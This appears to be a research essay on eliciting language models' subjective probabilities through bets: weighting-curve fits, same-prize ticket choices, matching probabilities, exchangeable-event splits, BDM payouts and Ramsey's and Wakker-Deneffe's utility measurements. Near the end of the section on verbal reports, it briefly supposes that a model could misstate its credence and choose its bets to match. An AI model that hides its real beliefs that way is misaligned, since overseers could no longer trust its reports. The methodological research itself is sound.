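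The estimates by Wang and colleagues have a different problem. Their choice rule has no parameter for choice sensitivity, so utility curvature also has to account for noise. One of their choices is between a safer lottery (a 30% chance of $40, otherwise $10) and a riskier one (a 10% chance of $68, otherwise $5). Under their rule, an agent with linear utility and no probability weighting takes the safer lottery over 99.9% of the time. A noisy model with the same utility might take it 78% of the time, a rate the rule would match almost perfectly with square-root utility. Because the fit estimates γ and the curvature together, an error in one can distort the other.

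The two highest values of γ are the least reliable. In both fits, the loss-aversion factor appears to have ended at a limit of its permitted range. Qwen2.5 7B's choices were also about as unpredictable, on average, as a 70–30 split on every pair. Its 95% interval for γ is narrow, from 3.50 to 3.78, but it reflects only sampling error, not uncertainty about the choice of formula. The prompt template also lists the two options in a fixed order, so position bias may have affected any of the seven estimates.

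Tak and colleagues fitted a different weighting formula to the certainty equivalents of Qwen3 4B, and the curve was nearly straight when the model reasoned before answering. The lotteries in their appendix have winning chances of 30% to 70%, so we can't infer much from this result about how the model treats a chance of 1% or 5%.

### Probabilities in words

The second half of *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* is relevant to event bets because event descriptions rarely contain numbers. In it, Wang and colleagues replaced the percentages with expressions such as "likely" and "very unlikely". To find out what each expression meant to a model, they had the model choose between a stated chance of winning $100 and, for example, being "likely" to win $100. They assigned the expression the stated chance at which the model chose each option half the time.

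Some of the values are hard to accept as the meanings of the expressions. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the value was 46% for "likely" and 5% for "somewhat likely", whereas people put them at about 80% and 70%. For Qwen2.5 7B, it was 5% for "likely" and 20% for "unlikely". These cases suggest that something other than meaning affected the choices, although Wang and colleagues consider the values broadly consistent with human readings. Like Ellsberg's test, this one offers a choice between a known chance and a vague one, so a model that avoids vague chances would give every expression too low a value. The prompt template also put the stated chance first, which would have the same effect on a model that favours the first option.

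Wang and colleagues then reran the original lotteries on five models with words in place of numbers. The table shows the fitted γ.

| Model | Numbers only | Words in the riskier option | Words in both options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.48 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.58 | 1.41 | 1.33 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.65 | 1.04 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.90 | 1.46 | 1.74 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.66 |

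When words replace numbers in both options, Mistral 7B's weight for a 10% chance falls from 0.19 to 0.05. Wang and colleagues conclude that models can choose differently when words and numbers express the same probability. That may be right, but the words did not always match the numbers they replaced. For Llama 3.1 8B, "very unlikely" and "almost certain" replaced 10% and 90%, although their measured values were 31% and 88%. The researchers rescaled each pair to sum to 100%, so the phrase that replaced 10% was assigned a value of 26%. For Qwen2.5 32B, the corresponding value was 32%. If a model didn't rescale the words in the same way, the mismatch would appear in the fit as probability weighting.

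Qwen2.5 14B is a better test, because its replacement for 10% was 11% after rescaling. Its γ still nearly doubled, so poor matching can't explain every shift. However, the theory fitted this model's choices poorly in the numerical version, which makes the starting value of 0.90 doubtful. A curve fitted to percentages may therefore not apply to bets described in words, as nearly all event bets are.

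### Weighting, arithmetic or noise

None of these fits isolates probability weighting. For the frontier reasoning models, maximising expected payoff is a simpler explanation and fits the choices about as well as weighting does. For the smaller models in the study by Wang and colleagues, noise and position bias are at least as plausible as weighting. Arithmetic errors are harder to assess in that study because the prompts told models to answer directly or not to calculate expected values.

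A few changes to the lotteries would help to separate the explanations. Suppose a model switches at 18.6 points for a 10% chance of 100 points:

- **Change the prize to 87 points.** If the cause is weighting and utility is a straight line, the price should stay at 18.6% of the prize, or about 16 points. Arithmetic errors should be more common with 87 than with 100, so they would make the prices less regular.
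- **Change the range of sure amounts.** Under pure noise, a price inferred from the number of sure amounts taken moves towards the middle of the new range. Weighting keeps the switching point where it was.
- **Write the chance as "1 in 10".** Weighting applies to the probability and not to its notation. If the price changes, the model is probably reacting to the format.

A curve that stays steady through all three changes could still come from the role the model is playing. When Tak and colleagues prompted Qwen3 4B to act afraid, its fitted curve gave low weight even to high stated chances. In their example of this kind of prompt, a model works out that expected value favours the gamble, then declines it because the user wants it to show fear. The refusal did not come from misjudging the odds, but a researcher who saw only the model's choices would have fitted a weighting curve to role-play.

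## Comparing confidence with bets that pay the same prize

Correcting an event ticket's price for utility curvature, loss aversion or probability weighting requires a fitted curve, and a curve fitted to lotteries may not apply to events. Another design avoids prices by having the model choose between two tickets. One pays a prize M if event A occurs, the other pays the same prize if event B occurs, and each pays nothing otherwise. If the model takes the ticket on A, we can infer that it considers A more likely than B, however curved its utility is.

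### Why the utility function drops out

Let P(A) and P(B) be the agent's credences. The expected utility of the ticket on A is P(A) × u(M) + (1 − P(A)) × u(0), and the ticket on B has the same formula with P(B). Subtracting one from the other gives

EU(ticket on A) − EU(ticket on B) = [P(A) − P(B)] × [u(M) − u(0)].

The second bracket is positive for any agent that prefers the prize to nothing, which includes every agent whose utility increases with points. The difference therefore has the same sign as P(A) − P(B), and the agent takes the ticket on the event it considers more likely. This holds even if both events can occur together, because both tickets then award M.

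Suppose the credences are 0.6 and 0.5 and the prize is 100 points. With linear utility, the ticket on A is better by 0.1 × 100 = 10 units of expected utility. With square-root utility, it is better by 0.1 × 10 = 1 unit. The curvature of the utility function changes the size of the advantage but not which ticket is better.

Probability weighting drops out in a similar way. If the agent weights its credences with a function w, the difference becomes

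[w(P(A)) − w(P(B))] × [u(M) − u(0)].

If w is strictly increasing, the larger credence has the larger weight, so the weighting doesn't change which ticket the agent chooses. At a γ of 0.61, credences of 0.6 and 0.5 have weights of 0.47 and 0.42. Neth proves that such an agent can be indifferent between the two tickets only if it considers the events equally likely. Bob, who pays only 10 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if a fair coin lands heads, still values a dollar on heads and a dollar on tails equally. Loss aversion has no effect either, because neither ticket can lose points.

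Many bets in studies of language models lack this protection because their amounts change with the odds. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) includes a choice between a sure 100 and a bet that pays 100/*p* if an event occurs, where *p* is the intended threshold. For a threshold of 0.25, the bet pays 400. An agent with linear utility takes the bet at any credence above 0.25, but one with square-root utility needs a credence above 0.5. Both would switch at 0.25 if the sure 100 were replaced with a 25% chance of 400.

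### What the proof assumes

The result depends on five premises:

1. The model prefers the prize to nothing. How much it prefers the prize doesn't matter.
2. A ticket's value depends only on the two outcomes and the model's credence in the winning event. A taste for known odds, or for one of the topics, would break this premise.
3. If the model weights probabilities, it applies the same increasing function to both events.
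4. The prize is worth the same to the model whichever event occurs, and so is getting nothing.
5. The model understands the terms and treats them as binding.

The first premise is far weaker than the straight-line utility assumed in the simple inference from prices, although it still requires the model to value points. The fourth premise is the most worrying. Suppose A and B cannot both occur, and the prize adds *v*(A) to the agent's utility if A occurs and *v*(B) if B occurs. The agent then compares P(A) × *v*(A) with P(B) × *v*(B). If the prize is worth 1.5 times as much when A occurs, an agent with a credence of 0.4 in A and 0.5 in B takes the ticket on A, just as an agent who considers A more likely would.

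People show this effect in bets on their own performance, which they tend to favour over equivalent random bets. In *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters Controlling for Control* (Benoît, Dubra and Romagnoli, 2020), participants under a same-prize method reported beliefs about themselves that were 18% higher than their true beliefs.

### Matching an event to a stated chance

A choice between bets on two events shows only which event the model considers more likely. To get a number, a researcher can replace event B with a stated chance of winning the prize and vary that chance. *Zooming in on Ambiguity Attitudes* (Baillon and Emirmahmutoglu) defines the *matching probability* of an event as the objective probability at which a person is indifferent between receiving €300 with that probability and receiving €300 if the event occurs. Under the five premises, the matching probability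 equals the person's credence in the event.

The quickest search is bisection, in which each question tests the middle of the remaining range. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.6 in E and is offered a choice between two tickets with the same prize. One pays if E is true, and the other pays if a ball drawn at random from an urn of 128 is red.

| Red balls out of 128 | Stated chance | Model takes | Remaining range |
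|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 50% | ticket on E | 64 to 128 |
| 96 | 75% | urn | 64 to 96 |
| 80 | 62.5% | urn | 64 to 80 |
| 72 | 56.3% | ticket on E | 72 to 80 |
| 76 | 59.4% | ticket on E | 76 to 80 |
| 78 | 60.9% | urn | 76 to 78 |
| 77 | 60.2% | urn | 76 to 77 |

Seven answers without errors leave a range of one ball, or 1/128, which places the credence between 0.594 and 0.602.

The first row of this table also distinguishes the two agents who both paid 36 points for the 100-point ticket. With 64 red balls, the agent with a credence of 0.36 takes the urn and the agent with a credence of 0.6 takes the ticket on E.

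Neth gives a version that doesn't assume the agent accepts the stated chance. If an agent is indifferent about which ticket in a lottery wins it the prize, it considers the lottery fair, and *k* tickets out of *n* have a probability of *k*/*n* for that agent. The event's probability then lies between two nearby fractions, and the researcher can narrow the gap between them. For a language model, it would be enough to check a few pairs, such as a prize on ticket 7 against the same prize on ticket 90.

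### Dividing a range without stated chances

The exchangeability method compares events only with other events. Baillon (2008), in *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities Through Exchangeable Events*, calls two events exchangeable if an agent doesn't mind swapping the outcomes attached to them. The agent then considers them equally likely. If the events are also complementary and the agent's credences in them sum to one, the agent's credence in each is one half.

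To apply this to the length of a little-known river, a researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Offer a prize if the river is shorter than some length, or the same prize if it is at least that long, and adjust the length until the model is indifferent. If that happens at 340 km, each side has a credence of 0.5.
2. Offer the prize for "under *x*" or for "between *x* and 340 km", and adjust *x* in the same way. If the model is indifferent at 250 km, each part has a credence of 0.25.
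3. Split the upper half too. If the dividing point is 460 km, the model's credence that the river is at least 460 km long is 0.25.

Further splits give eighths and sixteenths. The prompts never mention a probability, so a model's attitude to known odds is less likely to affect its choices. Baillon's experiment with people found no sign that a preference for betting on familiar kinds of events affected the method. It also showed that the credences may not add up, possibly because people often judge an event more likely when its description lists the parts separately. Comparing "under 250 km" with "at least 460 km" tests for this problem, because the method implies that the two are equally likely but never compares them directly.

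An error in one step also carries into the next. If the model's credence that the river is under 340 km is 0.54 rather than 0.5, splitting that range into two equally likely parts gives each a credence of 0.27, not 0.25. Cerroni, Notaro and Shaw, in *Eliciting and estimating valid subjective probabilities*, also warn that people who notice that the questions are linked may answer strategically to get better bets later. Asking a language model each question in a new conversation largely removes that opportunity.

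### Paying in chances of one prize

Some experiments ask for a number and use the same principle to reward an honest answer. In the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism, or BDM, a person reports a confidence *c* and a computer draws a number *x* between 0 and 1. If *x* is below *c*, the person wins the prize if the event occurs. Otherwise, the person wins it with probability *x*. When *x* is uniform and the true credence is *p*, the overall chance of winning is

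*cp* + (1 − *c*²)/2,

which is highest at *c* = *p*. With a credence of 0.6, reporting 0.6 gives a 68% chance of winning, and reporting 0.4 gives 66%. Utility curvature doesn't affect the best report, since the only outcomes are the prize and nothing.

*Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) used this mechanism, with a $5 prize, to measure confidence in the human group it compared with models. *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024) used it to measure people's confidence that an estimate was within three percentage points of the truth. *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (2025) explains its use for measuring confidence in a multiple-choice answer.

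The same change works for the Brier score. If the score sets the chance of winning a single prize rather than an amount of money, an agent with square-root utility also does best by reporting its actual credence. Under either scheme, though, a language model still only states a number, and the incentive works only if the model cares about the prize and follows the rule. Direct choices between two tickets are easier to interpret.

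### A worked example with noisy answers

Suppose a researcher wants a model's credence that Lake Baikal is more than 1,600 metres deep. One ticket pays 100 points if a named reference book gives a depth above 1,600 metres. The other pays 100 points if a ball drawn from an urn of 100 is red. The researcher runs each version 40 times in separate conversations, with ten runs for each combination of place and letter. These results are made up:

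| Red balls out of 100 | Times the model took the Baikal ticket |
|---|---|
| 50 | 39 of 40 |
| 60 | 35 of 40 |
| 70 | 22 of 40 |
| 80 | 5 of 40 |
| 90 | 1 of 40 |

In a softmax model fitted to these counts, the choices split evenly at 70.5 balls, which gives a matching probability of 0.705 with a 95% margin of error of about 0.02. The choice sensitivity is about 19 if the prize has a utility of 1 and winning nothing has a utility of 0.

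Bisection with single answers would be risky here. After a correct first answer at 50 balls, the next question would be at 75, where this model takes the wrong ticket about 30% of the time. A wrong answer there would keep the search above 75 whatever the later answers were. Using the majority of 25 runs at that step cuts the risk to about 2%. A fixed set of chances around the likely switching point, as in the table, is safer still because no single answer determines which questions follow.

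If the model reasons before it chooses, part of the spread may come from changes in its credence between runs rather than from careless choice. Smolin and Wilder had two models write several lines of reasoning about the same case and give a probability after each. Typically, about half the variation in the probabilities depended on which line of reasoning preceded them. If credence varies this way, the even split estimates the median of the credences the model reaches in different runs, as long as errors are equally likely in both directions.

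The researcher should then repeat the procedure for "1,600 metres or less". Suppose that matching probability is 0.25, with a similar margin. The two sum to 0.955, which falls short of 1 by somewhat more than noise would usually explain. If a dislike of event tickets lowered both figures and the model's credences are coherent, its credence in the greater depth lies between 0.705 and 0.75. The researcher can find this range without knowing how strong the dislike is, and it is narrow enough for many purposes.

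### When the answers do not fit together

As with prices, matching probabilities for E and not-E that sum to less than 1 can reflect either ambiguity aversion or incoherent credences. A sum above 1 suggests a preference for event tickets or incoherent credences. To tell these explanations apart, the researcher can ask the model to choose between a ticket on E and a ticket on not-E. If the model is indifferent between them but prefers an urn ticket with a 50% chance of winning to either one, ambiguity aversion is the more likely cause.

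Matching probabilities can sum to exactly 1 and still differ from the model's credences. *Ambiguity Attitudes in a Large Representative Sample* (Dimmock, Kouwenberg and Wakker, 2016) found that people tend to dislike unknown chances and to treat events as closer to 50–50 than they should. Suppose a model's matching probability is always 0.1 plus 0.8 times its credence. Credences of 0.9 and 0.1 then give matching probabilities of 0.82 and 0.18, which sum to 1.

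The distortion shows up in the matching probabilities for three events that cover all the possibilities and for their complements. With credences of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in the events, the same model has matching probabilities of 0.58, 0.34 and 0.18, which total 1.10. For the complements they are 0.42, 0.66 and 0.82, which total 1.90. If matching probability is a linear function of credence and the credences are coherent, the slope is the difference between the totals, 0.80, and the constant is (1.10 − 0.80)/3, or 0.10. Subtracting 0.10 from 0.58 and dividing by 0.80 recovers the credence of 0.6. Working out which of two events has the higher credence doesn't require this correction, because matching probability rises with credence.

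A model can also fail by choosing in a cycle, taking A over B, B over C and C over A. No three credences can explain these choices. A single cycle is weak evidence, since a model choosing at random in each pair would produce one a quarter of the time. If the cycle persists in the majority choices over many runs, with position bias removed, the model is probably responding to something that changes from pair to pair, such as which event is described more vividly.

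### Same-prize choices by language models

No published study appears to have measured a language model's matching probability for an event, but two experiments come close. In the urn test by Tak and colleagues, the known and unknown urns paid the same amount for a red ball. A strong preference for the known 50–50 urn is equivalent to one step of a bisection. It shows that the matching probability for red in the unknown urn is below one half, but not whether it is, for example, 0.49 or 0.2.

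Tak and colleagues also made Qwen3 4B choose the known urn less often, without giving it any new information about the balls, by adding a vector associated with sadness to its hidden activations. The vector may have altered the model's credence in red, but a change in the model's attitude to unknown odds seems more likely. Either change would have moved a matching probability.

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) used a game in which a model could answer a hard question itself or leave it to a teammate. The aim was to maximise the team's correct answers, so a correct answer counted the same whoever gave it. The model was therefore choosing between a bet on its own knowledge and a bet on the teammate's. The prompt showed the teammate's results on earlier questions but did not state its accuracy.

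Nearly all the models delegated more often to a more accurate teammate. They also tended to delegate questions they had got wrong in an earlier test, although this link was weak. After Ackerman controlled for visible signs of difficulty, the highest correlation across 17 models and four question sets was 0.3. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet delegated well enough for the team to be more accurate than either member alone, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two of the question sets.

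Some models rarely delegated even when the teammate had answered every earlier question correctly. Interpreting this as a matching probability would imply that the models were nearly certain about questions they often got wrong. A better explanation is that they had some reason to answer other than winning points, such as a trained habit of responding to questions. Ackerman suggests that training shaped these tendencies, and notes that OpenAI's models almost always leaned towards answering.

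The game could avoid this problem by having the model answer every question first. The researcher would then let it choose between one point if its answer is correct and one point with a stated probability, and vary that probability. A preference for answering would no longer give the model a reason to choose the bet on its answer, though it might still prefer to back its own answer.

### Whether the bet adds anything to a verbal report

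One objection to using bets is that a model may simply estimate the probability of each event and choose the ticket with the higher estimate, so the researcher could have asked for the probabilities and avoided hundreds of calls. This is a serious objection for strong models. Smolin and Wilder inferred a single degree of belief from a model's answers to many prompts, then tested how well one stated probability could replace it. The stated probability kept over 90% of the inferred belief's predictive performance in the best models, but much less in weak ones.

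But agreement between reports and choices has to be checked for each model, and there is evidence that choices can reflect information a report misses. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first without and then with an option to abstain. They measured confidence both from the probabilities of the answer tokens and by asking the model to rate its answer. Each measure helped predict abstention after controlling for the other, so the verbal rating alone did not explain the choices. In Gemma 3 27B, adding a vector associated with high confidence to the model's activations reduced abstention, and adding the opposite vector increased it.

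Abstaining is not a bet that pays the same prize, and the prompt encouraged caution by telling models that it was better to be safe than sorry. The experiment is evidence that confidence affects choices, but it does not measure credence.

Choices can also be worse evidence than reports. In *Heuristics when LLMs play a betting game*, kosti offered models a choice between a bet that paid 50 if a 1,024-sided die landed on a prime number and a bet with a varying payout if it did not. The models had to answer with one letter and no reasoning. The true chance of a prime is about 17%, and the models gave close estimates when asked directly, but their choices often implied very different probabilities. Claude Sonnet 4 kept choosing the non-prime bet until that bet paid only about 0.005, which implied that the chance of a prime was about 0.01%.

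Claude Sonnet 4 may have picked the likelier event and ignored the payouts, or it may have favoured the second option, which was always the non-prime bet. With equal prizes, a model that ignored the payouts would still choose correctly, because the likelier event is then the better bet, but a model that favoured the second option could still choose wrongly. The same-prize design therefore removes the effect of a model's utility, and also removes a multiplication that the model can get wrong.

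A researcher can test whether bets add anything for a particular model by collecting reports and choices separately and comparing them. Yamin and colleagues ask for a probability and an action in separate contexts, so a model can't just reuse a number it has already written. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* also leaves actions and payoffs out of the prompt for the probability, and averages five answers. If the average matches the switching point on a varied sample of events, the researcher can use reports, which are easier to collect, for similar events. If not, choices between two events without stated chances may help locate the difference, because they give the model less reason to produce a number before choosing. These methods don't ensure that a model is honest, since a model that misstates its credence could choose its tickets to match.

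## Ramsey's method of measuring utility before belief

When bets pay the same prize, a researcher does not need to know the model's utility function. Many bets have other forms, though, and a researcher who has only a price, such as 36 points for a ticket, still has to interpret it. *Truth and Probability* (Ramsey 1931, written in 1926) proposed measuring utility first, from choices alone, and then using the utilities to measure belief. This method requires no formula for the utility curve and no stated probabilities.

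Elliott (2017), in *Ramsey Without Ethical Neutrality*, reconstructs the procedure, which Ramsey only sketched. With points as the outcomes, it runs like this:

1. Offer choices between outcomes to find how the agent ranks them. This shows that it prefers 100 points to 36, but not by how much.
2. Find a proposition that the agent believes to degree one half and has no interest in for its own sake, such as a coin landing heads.
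3. Use bets on the coin to find pairs of outcomes that differ equally in utility.
4. Assign utilities of 0 and 1 to two of the outcomes, and use the equal differences to fill in the others.
5. Find the sure outcome that the agent values the same as a bet on any other proposition, and calculate its credence from the utilities.

In step 2, the researcher offers 100 points on heads and nothing on tails, or the same amounts the other way round. If the agent has a credence of *p* in heads and finds the two bets equally good, then

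*p* × u(100) + (1 − *p*) × u(0) = *p* × u(0) + (1 − *p*) × u(100).

This simplifies to (2*p* − 1) × (u(100) − u(0)) = 0. The agent prefers 100 points to nothing, so *p* must be one half.

For step 3, suppose the agent is indifferent between a bet that pays *a* on heads and *d* on tails and one that pays *b* on heads and *c* on tails. The agent has a credence of one half in each side, so the credences cancel, leaving u(*a*) − u(*b*) = u(*c*) − u(*d*). *Notes to Frank Ramsey* (MacBride, Marion and colleagues, 2023) gives both derivations. In the simplest case, the second bet pays the same amount on both sides, so that amount is certain and its utility is halfway between those of the first bet's two prizes.

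Ramsey's method can use a belief to measure utility and then utility to measure belief without circularity, because the swap in step 2 requires only that the agent prefers one prize to the other, which the researcher already knows from the ranking. The swap also tests whether the agent considers the coin fair, so the researcher doesn't have to assume it. An agent that thought heads more likely would prefer to have the 100 points on heads, and the researcher would have to find another proposition.

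The method assumes that the agent's choices roughly maximise expected utility. According to Elliott, Ramsey knew that this was false in general but defended it as a useful approximation for deliberate choices, comparing it to Newtonian mechanics. In *Probability and Partial Belief*, a 1929 postscript, Ramsey replaced his psychological reading of degrees of belief with a consistency condition on the theory that people maximise expected utility. The later reading suits language models because it doesn't require a view on whether they have mental states.

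### Separating the two agents

An agent that pays 36 points for the 100-point ticket on E may have straight-line utility and a credence of 0.36, or square-root utility and a credence of 0.6. Let u(0) be 0 and u(100) be 1. The agent with straight-line utility values a coin bet on 100 points or nothing at 50 points. The agent with square-root utility values it at 25, so for that agent u(25) = 0.5. Further coin bets close in on the utility of 36 points:

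| Coin bet pays | Utility of the bet | Equally good sure amount |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 100 | 0.5 | 25 |
| 25 or 100 | 0.75 | 56.25 |
| 25 or 56.25 | 0.625 | 39.06 |
| 25 or 39.06 | 0.563 | 31.64 |
| 31.64 or 39.06 | 0.594 | 35.25 |
| 35.25 or 39.06 | 0.609 | 37.13 |

The utility of 36 points is therefore between 0.594 and 0.609, and interpolation gives 0.60. The agent's credence in E is (u(36) − u(0)) / (u(100) − u(0)), or 0.6. For the agent with straight-line utility, the same procedure gives 0.36 for both the utility and the credence.

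Coin bets can also distinguish between two explanations that fit the same prices for tickets on E and not-E. Prices of 36 and 16 points fit either square-root utility with coherent credences or linear utility with incoherent ones, but the price of the coin bet is 25 points with square-root utility and 50 with linear utility. Elliott considers it an advantage that his version of the method can measure credences that violate the laws of probability, since ordinary people's credences probably do.

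The inferred credence should not depend on the prizes. For the agent with square-root utility and an inferred credence of 0.6, a bet that pays 100 points if E occurs and 25 otherwise should have a utility of 0.8, which is 60% of the way from u(25) to u(100). The agent should therefore value the bet at 64 points. If it values the bet at an amount far from 64, expected utility doesn't describe its choices well enough to support the inferred credence.

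### Why the coin has to be neutral

The calculation for the swap assumed that 100 points are worth the same on heads as on tails. But some propositions change what an outcome is worth. In Elliott's example, the outcomes are owning a puppy and owning a kitten, and the proposition is that puppies spread disease and kittens don't. Ramsey therefore required an *ethically neutral* proposition, one whose truth or falsity makes no difference in itself to how the agent values any outcome.

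Suppose that 100 points are worth twice as much to an agent if some proposition is true, and that getting nothing has a utility of zero either way. An agent with a credence of one third in the proposition is then indifferent between winning the points if it is true and winning them if it is false, because 1/3 × 2 equals 2/3 × 1. The researcher would wrongly record a credence of one half. This error would not arise if the proposition were simply good news that added the same utility whichever bet the agent held, because the added utility would cancel.

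Choices between bets cannot rule out the harmful case, because they reveal only the product of the credence and the worth of the prize. Wakker and Deneffe (1996) point out in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities are Distorted or Unknown* that if utility depends on the event, one cannot compare its scale across events and so cannot infer probabilities. To test neutrality directly, the researcher would have to offer a choice between "100 points and heads" and "100 points and tails", as if the researcher could decide how the coin lands.

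Ramsey imagined a subject who believed that the researcher had "the power of the Almighty". Elliott cites Richard Jeffrey's objection that convincing someone of this would drastically change the beliefs the researcher wanted to measure. Richard Bradley suggests asking people to choose as if the options were real. A language model will usually go along with such a request, but it may appear indifferent between heads and tails only because it is repeating what people say about coins. A more practical safeguard is to measure the utilities again with an unrelated proposition, such as whether a numbered ball is odd or even. A mismatch between the two sets would suggest that at least one proposition affects how the model values the prizes, though this check would miss a distortion common to both.

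### Doing without neutral propositions

Elliott doubts that neutral propositions exist. Ramsey's definition relied on logical atomism, the view that all propositions are built from independent atomic ones, so that two possible worlds can differ in just one of them. Few philosophers now accept this view. Without it, one could define a proposition as neutral if adding it, or its negation, to any compatible proposition leaves the value unchanged. Even the proposition that a coin lands heads fails this definition. It is compatible with the proposition that either the coin lands heads and you receive $100,000, or it doesn't and someone kicks you in the shins. Adding heads makes this excellent news, and adding tails makes it bad news. One can construct a similar counterexample for any proposition that could be true or false.

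A narrower definition that considers only the outcomes used in the measurement blocks the trick. Elliott replies that we still have no good reason to assume that every agent has a suitable neutral proposition. This is a serious problem for Ramsey's aim of *defining* credence, since an agent without a neutral proposition would then have no credences. It matters less for measuring a model's utility for points, which requires only one proposition that is neutral for a few amounts.

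Elliott's alternative replaces identical outcomes with equally valued ones. Suppose an agent likes the coin to land heads. It values 90 points with heads the same as 100 points with tails, and 10 points with heads the same as 20 points with tails. The researcher offers two bets:

- 90 points on heads and 20 on tails
- 10 points on heads and 100 on tails

Each bet combines a better outcome and a worse one. The better outcomes are equally good, and so are the worse ones. If the agent is indifferent between the bets, its credence in heads must be one half, even though the coin is not neutral. Elliott proves that the rest of the procedure can work similarly.

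Elliott's theorem needs its own axiom, GRS 2. For any two outcomes, there must be a proposition with a credence of one half, an equally good version of the first outcome in which the proposition is true, and an equally good version of the second in which it is false. Elliott admits that this is contentious, because some outcomes may have a value that no other outcome shares. He argues that exceptions should be rare, since we can usually imagine the same world with a different result for some distant coin toss that affected nobody. An exception would leave some utilities undefined without undermining the others.

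The alternative makes the theory sounder, but the experiment is no easier, because the agent still has to compare getting 90 points and heads with getting 100 points and tails, a choice that only Ramsey's almighty researcher could offer.

### An agent that gives one half too little weight

Probability weighting causes a different failure. Consider an agent with straight-line utility that treats a chance of one half as 0.42. It values a bet that pays 100 points on heads at 42 sure points, and values the same bet on tails equally, so it passes the swap test. Ramsey's method then sets u(42) at 0.5, and the weighting appears as curvature in the utility function. Wakker and Deneffe make this criticism and note that the method should overstate people's risk aversion because the average person underweights one half.

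The next table shows how the error affects inferred credences. The agent has linear utility, weights events by the curve that Tversky and Kahneman estimated for people, and always gives the better side of a coin bet a weight of 0.42.

| True credence in E | Price of the 100-point ticket | Credence from price alone | Credence from Ramsey's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 47 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
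| 0.9 | 71 | 0.71 | 0.80 |

The method reduces the error for the two likelier events but increases it for the unlikely one, because the false curvature raises every inferred credence and this agent already overvalued the bet on the unlikely event. Changing the prizes may not expose the problem, because the same agent values a bet that pays 100 or 42 points exactly as the inferred curve predicts.

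The way a researcher asks for the price can also produce what looks like probability weighting. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) presents a model in which the difficulty of comparing a lottery with a list of sure payments distorts the prices, even if direct choices between lotteries show no distortion. If language models have similar difficulty, researchers would do better to compare coin bets with other coin bets. Wakker and Deneffe describe a 1957 study by Davidson, Suppes and Siegel that did this with people. It applied Ramsey's ideas to find six outcomes equally spaced in utility, and only one choice per person involved a sure outcome. The calculations still assumed that people gave a probability of one half a weight of one half.

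### The trade-off method

Wakker and Deneffe removed that reliance with their *trade-off method*. Every question compares two bets on the same event, and the researcher looks for the amount that makes them equally good. In this example the event is a coin toss, and the agent has square-root utility:

| Adjusted bet | Comparison bet | Equally good when |
|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ on heads, 100 on tails | 0 on heads, 144 on tails | *x*₁ = 4 |
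| *x*₂ on heads, 100 on tails | 4 on heads, 144 on tails | *x*₂ = 16 |
| *x*₃ on heads, 100 on tails | 16 on heads, 144 on tails | *x*₃ = 36 |
| *x*₄ on heads, 100 on tails | 36 on heads, 144 on tails | *x*₄ = 64 |
| *x*₅ on heads, 100 on tails | 64 on heads, 144 on tails | *x*₅ = 100 |

In each row, a gain on heads makes up for getting 100 points instead of 144 on tails. If heads has a weight of *s* in the agent's choices and tails has a weight of *t*, the first two rows give

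*s* × [u(4) − u(0)] = *t* × [u(144) − u(100)] = *s* × [u(16) − u(4)].

The weight *s* cancels, so the two steps on heads are equal in utility whatever the weights are, and the same is true of the other steps. If u(0) = 0 and u(100) = 1, the amounts 4, 16, 36 and 64 have utilities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8.

The agent with straight-line utility gives the better side of a coin bet a weight of 0.42, so each step is 0.42 × 44 / 0.58, or about 32 points, and its sequence is 0, 32, 64, 96. Because the steps are equal in points, the method correctly finds that the agent's utility is a straight line.

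The weights have to stay the same across questions. In some theories, an outcome's weight depends on whether it is the better or worse outcome in its bet, so the tails amounts here are never lower than the heads amounts. The outcomes should also be all gains or all losses. Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and colleagues extended the method in *Source‐dependence of utility and loss aversion* to also measure loss aversion, without assuming a formula for utility.

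The event can be anything, even one whose probability nobody knows, because its weight cancels. But the method corrects only the utilities. If the agent with straight-line utility has a credence of 0.6 in E and pays 47 points for the ticket, the ticket's correct utility is 0.47, which equals the weight the agent gives E rather than its credence. To find the credence, the researcher still has to invert the weighting function or find a stated chance that the agent values the same as E.

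Wakker and Deneffe tested the method on people who imagined choosing between two operations without knowing the exact chances of having each of two diseases. The average sequence for 41 people started at 6 years of life and continued to 11.3, 17.0, 23.1 and 31.5 years. The steps grew, which indicates concave utility. Under expected utility, the sure amounts that people matched to 50/50 gambles would have equaled the three middle values. They were lower, at 10.1, 15.2 and 21.4 years, and so implied more curvature. Underweighting a probability of one half would produce this result, but a second experiment, about money, found no significant difference between the two methods.

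Across both experiments, 16 of 81 people added the same amount each time. They could have had linear utility, or they could have been using an easy way to get through the questions. A language model that follows a number pattern could give the same kind of answers, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that its utility was linear.

### Running the method on a language model

A coin toss in the prompt is a reasonable neutral proposition if the model is indifferent to swapping the prizes for heads and tails after the researcher has balanced the positions and labels of the options. To avoid well-known random devices, the researcher could use a factual question whose two answers the model finds equally good to bet on, such as whether a little-known river is shorter than 340 km.

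The method also needs a scale of outcomes that the model ranks consistently. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted rankings to the choices of seven models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, between outcomes concerning religions, animals, countries and policies. These rankings predicted 94% of the models' other choices on average. This is good evidence that models can rank outcomes consistently, but outcomes of this kind can't be adjusted gradually until two bets are equally good. Points can be adjusted this way, and they work as prizes as long as the model cares about them. The paper also reports a gap between the models' preferences and their behaviour, so a consistent ranking doesn't ensure that an outcome works as a prize.

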